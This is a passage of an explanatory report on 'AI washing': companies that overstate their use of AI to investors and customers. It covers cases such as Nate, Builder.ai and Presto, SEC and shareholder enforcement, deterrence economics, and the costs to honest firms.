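| PitchBook | World, 2025 | More than half |
| Bain | World, 2025 | Just over a quarter |

The data companies may include different deals or define an AI company differently, and either could explain part of the gap. Classifying a single company can affect the totals. Databricks, which sells data software as well as AI tools, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 3% of the world's venture funding. As in 2019, the data companies, rather than the start-ups, often choose which businesses these totals label as AI.

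A few giant deals account for much of the money. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) gives the US total for the first quarter of 2026. PitchBook's figures show that five companies received $195.6 billion of it, leaving about $72 billion for every other start-up in the country. The totals therefore mostly reflect companies such as OpenAI and provide very little evidence of whether a ten-person start-up raises more by adding "AI" to its pitch.

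The same problem affects average deal sizes. In 2025, AI companies raised more than half of the money through nearly a third of the deals, so their average deal was more than twice as large as the average for other companies. A few very large rounds could produce that ratio even if most AI start-ups raised no more than other companies.

To measure what the label is worth, a researcher would have to compare start-ups that call themselves AI companies with others that don't but have the same sales, growth, staff and stage of funding. None of these counts makes that comparison. It is getting harder to make, because a start-up can now rent a capable model and truthfully say that its product uses AI. MMC predicted in 2019 that the distinction between AI companies and other software companies would eventually disappear.

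### Nate

Nate is the clearest alleged case of investors paying for AI that did not exist. Albert Saniger founded the company around 2018 to let shoppers buy from any online shop with a single tap. The app was supposed to choose the size, fill in the billing and delivery details and confirm the purchase by itself. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger told investors Nate could do this "without human intervention", except in "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million based partly on such claims.

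Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre filled in the forms by hand. Nate later added a centre in Romania, according to *The First Real Test*, an account of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but the system never completed purchases consistently. Before the busy shopping season of 2021, Saniger allegedly told his engineers to build simple bots, although he had assured investors that Nate did not use them.

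An investor could easily have tried the app and come away impressed. Nate allegedly gave investors' orders priority so that they would go smoothly. Saniger also allegedly told one investor that the app had a "success" rate of 93% to 97%, but that rate measures only how many orders go through, so a careful worker could do just as well as software.

Staffing records would have revealed far more. Suppose an app handles 10,000 orders a day and a person needs three minutes for each. Completing them all by hand would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. If people handled only the 5% that were edge cases, three or four shifts would be enough. Even an investor who didn't understand AI could have seen the difference by comparing the contractors' invoices with the number of orders.

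An internal dashboard showed the automation figures, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. A refusal to show investors these figures should have been a warning, since automation was the main thing they were paying for and they could have agreed to keep the data confidential.

In June 2022, The Information reported that people were doing the work (Fortune, 2025). Saniger allegedly kept saying that Nate used people only to check payments for risk, label data, train the system and handle edge cases. The company collapsed about a year later.

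US authorities charged Saniger in April 2025. He pleaded not guilty that December, and his $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). By mid-2026 the court had scheduled pretrial motions for September and a status conference for November 5. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to head towards a trial instead of a settlement. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, investors funded Nate mostly because of its AI label, when the company was actually a call centre whose workers typed in customers' orders.

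### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that made apps for businesses, raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. After it became insolvent in May 2025, a story spread on social media that its AI assistant, Natasha, had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be software.

Former employees disputed this in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. They said Builder.ai did use many human developers to make customers' apps, but the developers were not posing as a chatbot, and a separate team was building real tools that generated code with language models. An older accusation, that the company had some AI but exaggerated how much it did, is more credible. In 2019, when the company was still called Engineer.ai, The Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did most of the coding that the company attributed to AI.

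Builder.ai's accounts were a more serious problem. Bloomberg reported that the company had put its 2024 sales at about $220 million when they were around $50 million. It also reported that Builder.ai and the Indian company VerSe Innovation had billed each other for similar amounts over several years, which VerSe denied. If two companies each bill the other $10 million, both can report $10 million more in sales without either gaining any cash.

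Later investors and lenders probably cared most about Builder.ai's claim that its sales were growing, which inspecting the AI would not have tested. To test it, they would have had to compare reported sales with cash received from customers, then check whether Builder.ai was also paying any of its biggest customers.

Investors often value a young company at a multiple of its annual sales. An AI label can raise that multiple, while false accounts raise the reported sales. Suppose investors pay five times sales for ordinary software and eight times for AI. A start-up with sales of $10 million would be valued at $50 million as an ordinary software company and $80 million as an AI company. If it falsely reported sales of $40 million, those valuations would rise to $200 million and $320 million.

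| | Valued as ordinary software | Valued as AI |
|---|---|---|
| True sales, $10m | $50m | $80m |
| Reported sales, $40m | $200m | $320m |

The label alone adds $30 million and the false sales alone add $150 million, but together they add $270 million, because the label makes each invented dollar of sales worth $8 instead of $5. In this example, most of the increase comes from the false sales, and the label makes it larger. Something similar may have happened at Builder.ai, although nobody outside the deals knows what its investors would have paid for an ordinary software company with the same figures.

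### Joonko

Joonko sold recruitment software that was supposed to use AI to help employers find candidates from under-represented groups. According to Hodge's account of the SEC's charges, its founder, Ilit Raz, raised at least $21 million, partly with falsified testimonials about the technology. The SEC alleged that Raz misled investors by claiming to have more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US companies, and backing this up with forged contracts and bank statements.

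A testimonial from a well-known employer seems to show that the AI works, which is the hardest thing for an investor to judge. If a big company has tested the product and keeps paying for it, the investor has less need to examine the code. So the alleged forgeries, though they were about customers, also supported the AI claim.

An investor could easily have called the supposed customers, using phone numbers from the companies' own websites instead of ones that Raz provided, and asked the bank to confirm the account balance and payments directly. The same forgeries could have sold almost any software, so the invented customers were the main reason investors put money in. The AI label probably helped Joonko get their attention initially.

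### When human labour is an honest prototype

Start-ups can have good reasons to have people do the work behind an early product. If 50 customers try a service that staff run by hand and none comes back, the founders have saved the cost of building software nobody wants. If customers do return, the staff's work can supply the data that an AI system needs, and the company may still need people later to handle unusual cases.

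Saniger allegedly gave reasons like these for Nate's use of workers, so the dispute is about how much of the work people did. A company that says people complete 5% of its orders is accurately describing an AI product with human support if the figure is true, but is deceiving investors if people complete nearly all the orders.

The proportion matters to investors because it affects how much the company keeps from each order and whether it must hire more people to grow. Suppose a service charges $1 an order. If software costs 5 cents an order, the company keeps 95 cents. If a worker costs 60 cents, it keeps 40 cents and has to hire as orders increase. An investor might reasonably fund the second business at a lower price, in the hope that it turns into the first.

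Using human labour becomes deceptive when a founder says the automation already works, or hides the workers from someone whose decision depends on knowing about them. A start-up that lets test users believe they are dealing with software, but tells its investors exactly how many people are involved, doesn't cheat the investors. The users may still object, particularly if strangers are reading their receipts or card details. One adviser quoted by Hodge recommends saying where people are still involved and calling such a product "AI-assisted" instead of "AI-powered".

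Outsiders can also get the proportion of human work wrong. According to reports in 2024, about 1,000 workers in India checked almost three-quarters of the transactions at Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where AI is supposed to work out what each customer has taken. Amazon called the reports erroneous and said the workers were reviewing the system. It can be hard to tell from outside whether workers are checking purchases to improve a system or because it can't bill customers correctly. An investor would need to know how often the workers changed the bill and whether they had to finish before the customer was charged.

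## What does a false AI claim cost the firm that makes it?

US companies have usually paid little in fines for false AI claims. Presto Automation raised about $65 million while misleading investors about an AI order-taking system that relied on people abroad to type in orders, and it paid no fine. Shareholder suits and criminal charges can cost far more, but the most severe cases mostly involve invented customers or revenue, so a manager who exaggerates the technology but keeps honest accounts runs a smaller risk.

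### What a US court needs to see

Shareholders who sue over a false claim mostly use Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They have to show that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement of fact;
- the statement was "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would have cared about it;
- the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about it;
- investors relied on it;
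- the falsehood, and not something else, caused their loss.

The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. If the company was selling securities, the SEC can also use Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which requires proof only of negligence.

Vague praise usually fails the first two tests. A phrase such as "AI-driven innovation" contains nothing a court could find false, and judges assume that reasonable investors ignore such boasts, which lawyers call puffery. But a claim that software handles 95% of orders can be checked by counting the orders.

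Under a 1995 law, shareholders generally can't win a suit over a listed company's forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings. This protection covers most of what managers say about AI and productivity, since they mainly predict future gains. It doesn't apply to SEC cases or to a company's first sale of shares to the public.

The last requirement also lets some firms avoid liability for false claims. Suppose an investor pays $8 for a share because of a false AI claim, and the price falls to $4 over six months as enthusiasm for AI stocks fades. Unless a news report or an admission exposes the claim and the price drops in response, the investor will struggle to prove that the falsehood caused the loss.

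### Small fines from the SEC

The SEC's first two cases over false AI claims, in March 2024, ended in fines of $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions. The SEC (2024) found that from 2019 to 2023 Delphia had advertised an AI system that learned from its clients' data to pick investments, though it had no such capability. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. The Logic reported that Delphia's chief executive, Andrew Peek, told clients the SEC's press release was "more of a marketing stunt". He later wrote that he had not meant to dispute the facts. In November 2024, Seward & Kissel (2024) summarised another settlement over AI trading claims, which covered the adviser, its chief executive and a board member.

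Presto made more elaborate claims about Presto Voice, its product for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), every unit in use until September 2022 ran on another company's technology, which Presto called "our technology" in filings. Presto then introduced its own system, which turned speech into text. It told investors that the product eliminated human order taking, but workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order.

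Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. The rate would have been 100% even if workers abroad had typed in every order. In January 2023, one executive complained internally that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained the workers' role in its filings only that autumn, after learning that the SEC was investigating. By then it was testing a better version, which still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

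In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine, after considering its finances, corrections and cooperation. Nasdaq had already suspended trading in its shares. A fine would have fallen on shareholders, some of whom Presto had misled. But companies short of cash are the most tempted to make false claims, and they have less reason to fear the SEC if they can expect leniency.

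The penalty was also small in the case of GenesisAI, a start-up that planned an online marketplace for AI products. It raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors, or about $1,300 each. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company projected revenue of up to $250 million and advertised a nonexistent customer waiting list. The SEC alleged only negligence, and Cheishvili, the founder, agreed to pay about $109,000 including interest, or 2% of what the company had raised, without admitting the allegations.

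| Case | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | AI that learned from clients' data | $225,000 fine |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | "Expert AI-driven forecasts" | $175,000 fine |
| Presto, 2025 | No human order taking | No fine |
| GenesisAI, 2026 | Revenue and customers for an AI marketplace | Founder pays about $109,000 |

Criminal penalties are much harsher. Paul Roberts, who ran the advertising technology company Kubient, went to prison for a year and a day after pleading guilty. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that Kubient advertised impressive results for its software for detecting fake ad views, although the company had analysed no actual data. Prosecutors, however, described the scheme as accounting fraud. The charges against the founder of Nate mainly concern the technology, so his case will better test whether exaggerating AI alone can lead to prison.

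### Fewer cases against listed companies

The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 30, 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 the year before that, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries fell more steeply, from 56 to 16 in a year, and the median settlement fell from $4 million to $1 million, according to Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026). Half of the 16 actions concerned company reporting or disclosure on any subject.

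The SEC says it prefers serious cases to numerous ones. In a speech quoted in *SEC Enforcement* (2026), its enforcement director, David Woodcock, described the change as deliberate and called for going "back to basics". The SEC (2026) also set up a working group on fraud against small investors. In a recent case that fits that aim, the SEC alleges that two shell entities used WhatsApp groups and non-existent AI trading signals to take $12.5 million from more than 300 people, as Romero reports in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026). The alleged scheme did not rely on AI claims alone, since it also involved impersonating real financial advisers.

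For now, a listed company has less reason to fear the SEC over AI washing than it did in 2024, but the agency is still concerned about the practice. DLA Piper's *SEC emphasizes focus on “AI washing” despite perceived enforcement slowdown* (2025) reports that officials called it an immediate priority in May 2025. In October 2026, Woodcock said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). WilmerHale expects the number of cases to recover, partly because the SEC's AI tools should help it spot anomalies earlier.

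### More suits from shareholders

While the SEC brought fewer cases, shareholders brought more. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), which draws on data from Stanford Law School, counts AI-related class actions in federal courts:

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Many of these suits have little to do with pseudo-AI. Of the 15 in early 2026, only three concerned a company's use of AI, while the others involved companies that develop AI or supply its hardware and data centres. A suit against a chip maker over its sales forecasts can count as AI-related even if it doesn't accuse the company of faking AI. Still, Weiner cites data from the consulting firm Secretariat showing that a significant majority of 51 AI-related suits over five years accused companies of overstating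 their AI.

All 15 suits relied on Section 10(b), so the shareholders have to show intent or recklessness. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, but those facts must already point strongly to intent. Shareholders normally can't demand the company's internal documents until they have passed this test, so they wouldn't have evidence like the executive's message at Presto when they need it.

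A judge dismissed all the claims that shareholders brought over iLearningEngines' reported revenue and barred them from filing the suit again. The company, which sold AI software for business training and automation, listed on Nasdaq in April 2024 and was once worth more than $2 billion, according to Information Age. It later went bankrupt. Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that represented the former chief executive, announced on March 27 that the shareholders had failed to plead a false statement that the law covers, intent, or a loss caused by the statement, and had not shown that they were entitled to sue.

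Three weeks later, Reuters' *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged the same chief executive and the former finance chief with inventing "virtually all" of the company's customers and revenue. The company had claimed about $421 million in revenue for 2023. Prosecutors allege that at least 90% of it was fake, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026).

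The charges are unproven, and the judge found only that the shareholders had not alleged enough, not that the revenue was real. Prosecutors can obtain bank records and emails before they file charges, but shareholders can't do so before they sue. Even a successful suit might have recovered little, because shareholders with fraud claims against a bankrupt company are paid only after its lenders and suppliers.

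We can't infer from one ruling how often judges dismiss AI suits. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that settlements are getting larger across all subjects. But a settlement mostly moves money between shareholders. The company or its insurer pays, so people who own the shares now compensate people who bought them earlier, and the manager who made the claim may pay nothing.

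### Short sellers can do more damage than a fine

Innodata's shares fell 30% after a short seller accused it of exaggerating its AI. A fall that size would wipe $90 million off a company worth $300 million, which is 90 times the SEC's median settlement with a listed company in 2026. A short seller doesn't have to prove intent or wait for a court, and its report can also give shareholders the facts they need for a lawsuit.

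When a short seller's accusation drives down the share price, the fall often doesn't punish the people who made the false claim. Everyone who owns the shares that day loses money, including people who bought because of the claim, while a manager who has already sold loses nothing. The company itself suffers mainly if it needs to raise more money. Short sellers can also profit from an accusation that turns out to be wrong. Shares in tiny companies are hard to short, so short sellers are least likely to investigate the companies where an AI label can raise the price most.

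### Advertising law in the United States and Europe

False claims to customers come under different rules. Hodge describes a campaign that the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, began in September 2024. The agency took action against sellers of an "AI lawyer" service, an AI tool for writing fake reviews and schemes that promised to use AI to make money through online shops. The advertising industry also polices itself to some extent. In response to an inquiry by its National Advertising Division, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung have revised or withdrawn some claims about AI products.

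The European Union and the United Kingdom rely mostly on general laws against misleading consumers and spreading false information about listed shares. The UK's competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. This potential fine is far larger than the SEC's fines, but its effect depends on whether the authority brings cases over AI. Morris and Seling describe a survey by trademark lawyers on how existing law on unfair competition and deceptive practices applies to AI washing in several jurisdictions, including Europe.

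A false AI label can also create compliance work under the EU's AI Act. James Clark, a lawyer quoted by Hodge, warns that customers and regulators may assume that anything sold as AI is a regulated AI system. A company that relabels ordinary software could then have to document risks its product doesn't pose, or at least explain to every large customer why the Act doesn't apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which delays part of this work.

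### Do customers punish false claims?

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested how customers react when they learn whether a company told the truth about using AI. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. In every version, the customer later fell ill and received less coverage than expected. The participants then learned whether the company had used AI to calculate the coverage, and rated the company from 1 to 7.

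| Average rating | Said it used AI | Said it did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Did use AI | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| Did not use AI | 2.44 | 3.39 |

The paper compares an honest company with a lying one that made the same claim. When both said they used AI, the lying company did about as well as the honest one (2.44 against 2.49). When both said they didn't, the lying company did much worse (2.12 against 3.39). Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that people punish companies for falsely denying that they use AI, but not for falsely claiming that they do. They suggest that customers have come to expect companies to exaggerate their AI, and see hiding it as a betrayal.

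A manager faces a different choice, because the company's technology is fixed and only the claim can change. Companies without AI were rated 2.44 when they falsely claimed to use it and 3.39 when they told the truth, a difference of almost a full point. Falsely denying the use of AI lowered the rating of companies that had it by only 0.37 points. Willingness to renew the policy followed the same pattern, falling by 0.84 points after a false claim and 0.09 after a false denial. With about 100 people in each group, the losses from false claims are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Read this way, the experiment gives companies a reason not to claim AI they don't have.

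Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because participants disliked the insurer's use of AI. An honest company that used AI scored so low that a dishonest one could hardly score lower. The result might be different for a product in which people want AI, such as a translation app. Participants also learned the truth on the next screen, whereas real customers may never find out.

An AI label that attracts investors may put off customers, even when it is true. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments in which people were less interested in buying products whose descriptions mentioned AI. In one experiment, the descriptions of a television were identical except for the words "artificial intelligence". Attitudes may have changed since then.

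### Does crime pay?

Allbirds gives an idea of how much a company can gain from an AI label. It sold shares after the price jumped, raising roughly $9 million more than it could have at the old price. Nobody has shown that its AI claims were false, but suppose another listed company gained the same amount through a false claim.

Two penalties matter for the company. An SEC case might cost $1 million, the median settlement in 2026. A shareholder suit might cost $15 million in settlement and lawyers' fees. The $15 million is an assumption, and probably high for such a small company.

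The chance of getting caught is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many listed companies make seriously false AI claims. The table assumes either 100 or 1,000 such companies a year. It also assumes that all eight of the SEC's disclosure cases against listed companies were against these companies, as were all 30 AI-related suits that shareholders would file in 2026 at the pace of the first half. That greatly exaggerates the risk, since most of those cases concerned something else.

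| | 100 false claims a year | 1,000 false claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an SEC case | 8% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a shareholder suit | 30% | 3% |
| Expected cost | $4.6m | $0.5m |
| Expected profit on a $9m gain | $4.4m | $8.5m |

The false claim is profitable in both columns. The SEC's fine hardly matters, because the company would come out $8 million ahead even if it were certain to pay it. The lawsuit matters more, but its probability would have to reach about 60% before the company could expect to lose money.

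In the earlier formula, the manager who makes the claim compares a personal share of the gain with the chance of getting caught times the personal penalty. A manager who owns 5% of the company gains about $450,000, so a penalty like the GenesisAI founder's $109,000 wouldn't be a deterrent even if it were certain. But if prison and a ruined career are as bad to the manager as losing $10 million, a 4.5% chance of them is enough to offset the gain.

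Criminal charges are therefore the strongest deterrent, but only if managers think they could face them. The authorities alleged invented results, revenue or customers at Kubient, iLearningEngines and Joonko, so managers who only exaggerate what their software can do may feel safe. A conviction in the Nate case would give them less reason to feel that way. Punishment also doesn't always last. Trevor Milton, whom prosecutors charged over claims about his company Nikola's electric and hydrogen trucks, received a full presidential pardon in March 2025.

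The calculation leaves out costs that are hard to put in dollars, such as lost customers, staff who leave and years of dealing with lawyers. It also assumes the company can sell its shares before anyone finds out the claim is false. These figures therefore apply best to small companies that need money soon.

### Would stricter disclosure rules help?

Supporters of stricter rules want companies to describe their AI in a standard way, as the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended. If every company had to say which tasks its AI performs and how much of the work people do, investors could compare companies, and it would be much easier to prove that a specific answer was false than that a vague boast was. Outside checks would go further, because an auditor could sample Presto's orders and count how many a person had entered, without knowing anything about speech recognition. Weiner, who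 defends companies in such suits, expects disclosure standards to tighten, as they did when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after the dot-com crash.

One objection to increasing the risk of lawsuits is that honest companies would say less. Suppose a detailed description of a real AI system would help a company raise an extra $1 million, but carry a 4% chance of a $15 million lawsuit if the system later disappoints. The expected cost is $600,000, so the company publishes the description. If a new rule raises the chance to 8%, the expected cost becomes $1.2 million and the company doesn't publish it. Investors would then know less about the companies with the best technology.

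Defining AI is another problem. Some lawyers quoted by Hodge would reserve the term for systems that learn from data. That definition is clear enough today, but a company could meet it by adding a trivial learning feature to ordinary software. Tim Rosenberger of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, says most AI claims already "have enough of a basis in fact to evade regulation". A rule that depends on the term would encourage more such claims.

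Opponents also argue that fraud law already covers the serious cases. Quinn Emanuel points out that the SEC has used the same theories against Theranos, which lied about its blood tests, and against Nikola. This argument has some merit, since the SEC needed no new law to act against Presto or Delphia, and new rules would achieve little if it rarely enforced them.

But existing law acts late. Presto first gave investors its automation rate in January 2022 and didn't explain what the rate measured until the end of 2023. A narrower disclosure rule could have shortened that delay without defining AI. It could require any company that publishes an automation or accuracy figure to state how it calculated the figure and how much of the work people did. Companies that publish no such figure would have no new duties. The rule wouldn't stop vague boasting, but it would make the most persuasive claims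 easier for investors to check before they invest.

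## Does the reward for AI labels draw resources away from better uses?

The known cases of false AI labels have wasted very little money compared with the roughly $600 billion the United States is investing in AI in 2026. Much of the money investors lost in these cases went to other investors, so society did not become poorer by that amount. A bigger loss could come from the many companies that change what they build or research because investors pay extra for AI. General studies of share prices suggest this happens, but nobody has measured how much of it AI labels cause.

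### Transfers and losses

An inflated share price by itself only moves money between shareholders, and society loses only if real resources go to waste. If someone buys a share at $17 and sells it at $2, an earlier seller has the other $15 and may invest it in something better. But an engineer who spends a year on a demonstration nobody needs can't get that year back. Society loses what the engineer, and the chips and electricity used, would have produced elsewhere, minus what they produced on the demonstration.

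Even a bad purchase can mostly transfer money to the seller rather than use up resources. Shareholders of Opendoor, which buys and resells houses, alleged that its pricing algorithm could not adjust to changing markets and that people did much of the work. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the court upheld the allegation that Opendoor's AI claims were false. If such a company overpays for a house, the seller gets the extra money and the house still exists.

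Smartbird's spending is also hard to classify. The servers it bought went to a paying customer, so they were probably not wasted. Its much larger overheads are more likely to have been wasteful, although some of them probably came from closing down the shoe business.

### Do high share prices change what companies build?

If managers ignored the share price when deciding how much to invest, AI labels would transfer wealth but waste few resources. This premise is plausible, because US companies did not invest much more during the stock boom of the late 1920s, and their investment did not collapse after the crash of 1987.

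Later evidence suggests that prices do matter. Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, extended catering theory from dividends to capital spending. In their model, investors overvalue a company's investments for a while, and some shareholders will sell before the mistake becomes obvious. A manager who serves those shareholders keeps investing until the last dollar adds value of only

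1 / γ, where γ = 1 + αq / (q + p).

Here α is the initial overpricing, p is the rate at which it fades and q is the rate at which shareholders sell. If investors overvalue the company by 50% and both rates are 1 a year, the average shareholder sells after a year, when a little over a third of the overpricing remains. γ is then 1.25, so the manager accepts projects that return as little as 80 cents on the dollar. If the average shareholder stays for ten years, the minimum rises to about 96 cents.

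Polk and Sapienza tested this on US companies from 1963 to 2000. They treated "soft" profits, meaning unusually high earnings without the cash to match, as a sign that a company's shares were overpriced. An increase of one standard deviation in soft profits was associated with extra investment equal to about 7% of the average company's investment. The link was about twice as strong among companies that did a lot of research, whose projects are harder to value. It was also more than 70% stronger in 1998–2000 than over the whole period.

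Companies that invested unusually heavily later had lower share returns. The estimates imply that if one company invested twice as much as an otherwise similar one, its shares returned about 1.2 percentage points less a year. This pattern was stronger among companies with plenty of money than among those short of it. That suggests waste, because a rich company does not need an inflated share price to fund a good project.

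Polk and Sapienza cite a 2003 finding by Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler that mispricing also affects investment by companies that need to sell shares to fund it. Such a company may abandon a good project when its shares are underpriced, because selling them would give away too much of the business. Overpriced shares let it raise money for any project, and some of those projects may be worthwhile. To separate this effect from catering, Polk and Sapienza repeated their test without companies that had issued shares. Soft profits were still associated with extra investment, equal to about 5% of the average.

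They also cite an estimate for a whole economy, in which Japan's share bubble of 1987–1989 raised business investment by roughly 6% to 9%.

Enthusiasm for AI therefore probably affects what companies build, though the evidence isn't conclusive. Polk and Sapienza accept that the low later returns they found could reflect lower risk instead of earlier overpricing. An AI label may also cause less waste than overpricing in general, because a manager can get the reward by mentioning AI twice on an earnings call without building anything.

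### Do false claims make money dearer for honest companies?

False claims can stop honest companies from investing. Suppose an AI company needs $10 million and will be worth $50 million once it has the money. Investors can't tell it apart from pretenders that will be worth only $20 million, and they think 30% of applicants are pretenders. The average applicant will be worth 0.7 × $50 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $41 million, so investors ask for 24.4% of the company instead of 20%. The extra 4.4% costs the honest founders $2.2 million. If the project would add less than $2.2 million in value beyond the $10 million invested, they drop it, and society loses a useful project.

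Chinese lenders seem to have had trouble recognizing companies that overstated their AI work. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* covers mainland companies from 2015 to 2024 and identifies those that wrote more about AI than their AI patents would suggest. These companies were more likely to receive innovation subsidies, and at first they borrowed more cheaply than others. After China's 2021 five-year plan put AI first among its frontier technologies, these companies' borrowing costs rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points relative to other companies, or 1.3 million to 1.9 million yuan a year on a debt of 1 billion yuan.

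The paper's explanation is that the plan made lenders check AI claims more carefully. If so, lenders had been giving cheap loans to the wrong companies and partly corrected the mistake without any new penalty. But these companies may also have received cheap loans because they were safer or better connected.

Evidence from the most direct test of harm to other companies is much weaker. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation*, counted vague AI statements in the annual reports of 5,424 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2024. Companies applied for fewer environmental patents when others in their industry made more such statements. After accounting for a company's own vague statements, the effect of its peers shrank by almost half, to about 5% for each unit of the index, plus or minus about eight percentage points. The table marks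 this result as statistically significant, but it isn't, because the margin of error is larger than the effect.

Another problem with their index is that it multiplies the proportion of AI statements that are vague by the total number of AI statements, which just gives the number of vague ones. A company with 20 vague statements and 200 concrete ones therefore scores the same as a company with 20 vague statements and no concrete ones. A company that moved its researchers from environmental technology to real AI would also look as if it had stopped innovating.

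Venture capitalists currently pay more for start-ups with an AI label, so honest AI start-ups probably gain more from investor enthusiasm than they lose from investor suspicion. That could change if investors lose interest in AI.

### Companies outside AI

In 2026, the median US AI start-up was valued at $78 million before its Series A round (usually the first big one after seed funding), compared with $42.4 million for other start-ups, according to 商傳媒's *美國AI新創狂吸創投資金 佔比逾八成估值翻倍非AI業者* (2026). To raise $10 million at these valuations, an AI company gives up 11% of its shares, while a non-AI company gives up 19%. PitchBook, the source of the figures, wrote that competition for AI deals "leaves the rest of the market fighting for capital" (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

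At the seed stage, however, the gap was only 4% ($18.7 million against $18 million). Seed investors have the least information about a company, so a label should matter most to them. The gap widens a round later, when investors can look at growth and customers, which suggests that much of it reflects what AI companies have achieved. Alternatively, so many seed-stage companies may mention AI that the word no longer distinguishes them.

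Fund managers who back mostly non-AI founders are also raising less. 商傳媒 reports that fundraising by newer managers who invest in such companies early fell 35% in the first half of 2026, to about $12 billion. Small venture firms of every kind have struggled to raise money, so AI may not account for the whole drop.

Across the economy as a whole, AI investment seems to crowd out only a modest amount of other investment. Jessica Rindels and David Mericle of Goldman Sachs estimated that borrowing by AI companies had raised other companies' interest rates by 0.05 percentage points, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). A company with $100 million of debt would pay $50,000 more a year. Rindels and Mericle thought this might reduce investment outside AI by $10 billion, less than 2% of AI investment. Data centres are also taking builders and equipment from other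 projects, because contractors' margins are more than twice as high on data centres as on non-tech work.

Some evidence points the other way. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that after the release of ChatGPT, venture capital moved towards smaller, more frequent investments and more people started companies. But this may be because AI tools made it cheaper to start a business. The trend also may not have lasted, since 商傳媒 reports that the number of deals is falling while the amounts rise.

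Companies may be drawing people away from exploratory research. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes a study which found that young AI researchers were leaving top universities for company laboratories, where they produced less novel and influential exploratory science. Wells also reports that AI companies have outbid everyone else for memory chips, which raised consumer prices for the chips by more than 170% in a year.

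Nearly all of these costs come from real AI projects. If a company that trains powerful models hires a researcher away from a university, accurate labels would not have prevented the move. AI labels cause only the costs that would disappear if investors knew exactly what each company did, and none of these studies measures those costs separately.

### Spending on appearances

Competitors can push a company to exaggerate its investment in AI. *Caught up in the AI rat race* compares a US company's rank among its peers in the AI investment it describes with its rank in actual AI investment. Pressure from peers' technology led companies to overstate their investment, especially those with more to gain from the stock market. To reduce the risk that something else caused both the pressure and the overstatement, the study used sources of pressure that companies hadn't chosen, such as AI breakthroughs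 and tax credits for research. It also considers the opposite practice, "AI hushing", in which companies understate their AI to hide it from rivals.

This is good evidence that companies can talk about AI more than they spend on it, but writing a few extra paragraphs takes few resources. The harm would come from managers who cut research to fund the appearance of AI work. Li's American data and Wen and Guo's Chinese data both link more AI talk to fewer patents later, but neither establishes the cause. However, total research spending in the United States grew in 2025, according to the San Francisco Fed, entirely because of the largest companies that were positive about AI. Other companies did not add to that growth, which could mean that they spent on appearances, bought AI from suppliers or had a poor year.

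### Distrust after exposure

Exposing a false claim is useful if it makes investors wary of similar claims, but harmful if it makes them wary of everything called AI. In *The Cost of AI Washing*, Zhang and Damani (2026) looked for such spillover from three SEC enforcement actions to cryptocurrency markets, which have no disclosure requirements and where technology claims go unverified. They conclude that a technology label is a risk factor in its own right, so a company can suffer for what others using the same label did.

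The Chinese lenders reacted more usefully, by charging more to companies with few patents to support their AI claims. Which reaction is more common probably depends on whether investors can check those claims. A lender can look up patents, but a small shareholder who has just lost money on one AI company may find it easier to avoid the others.

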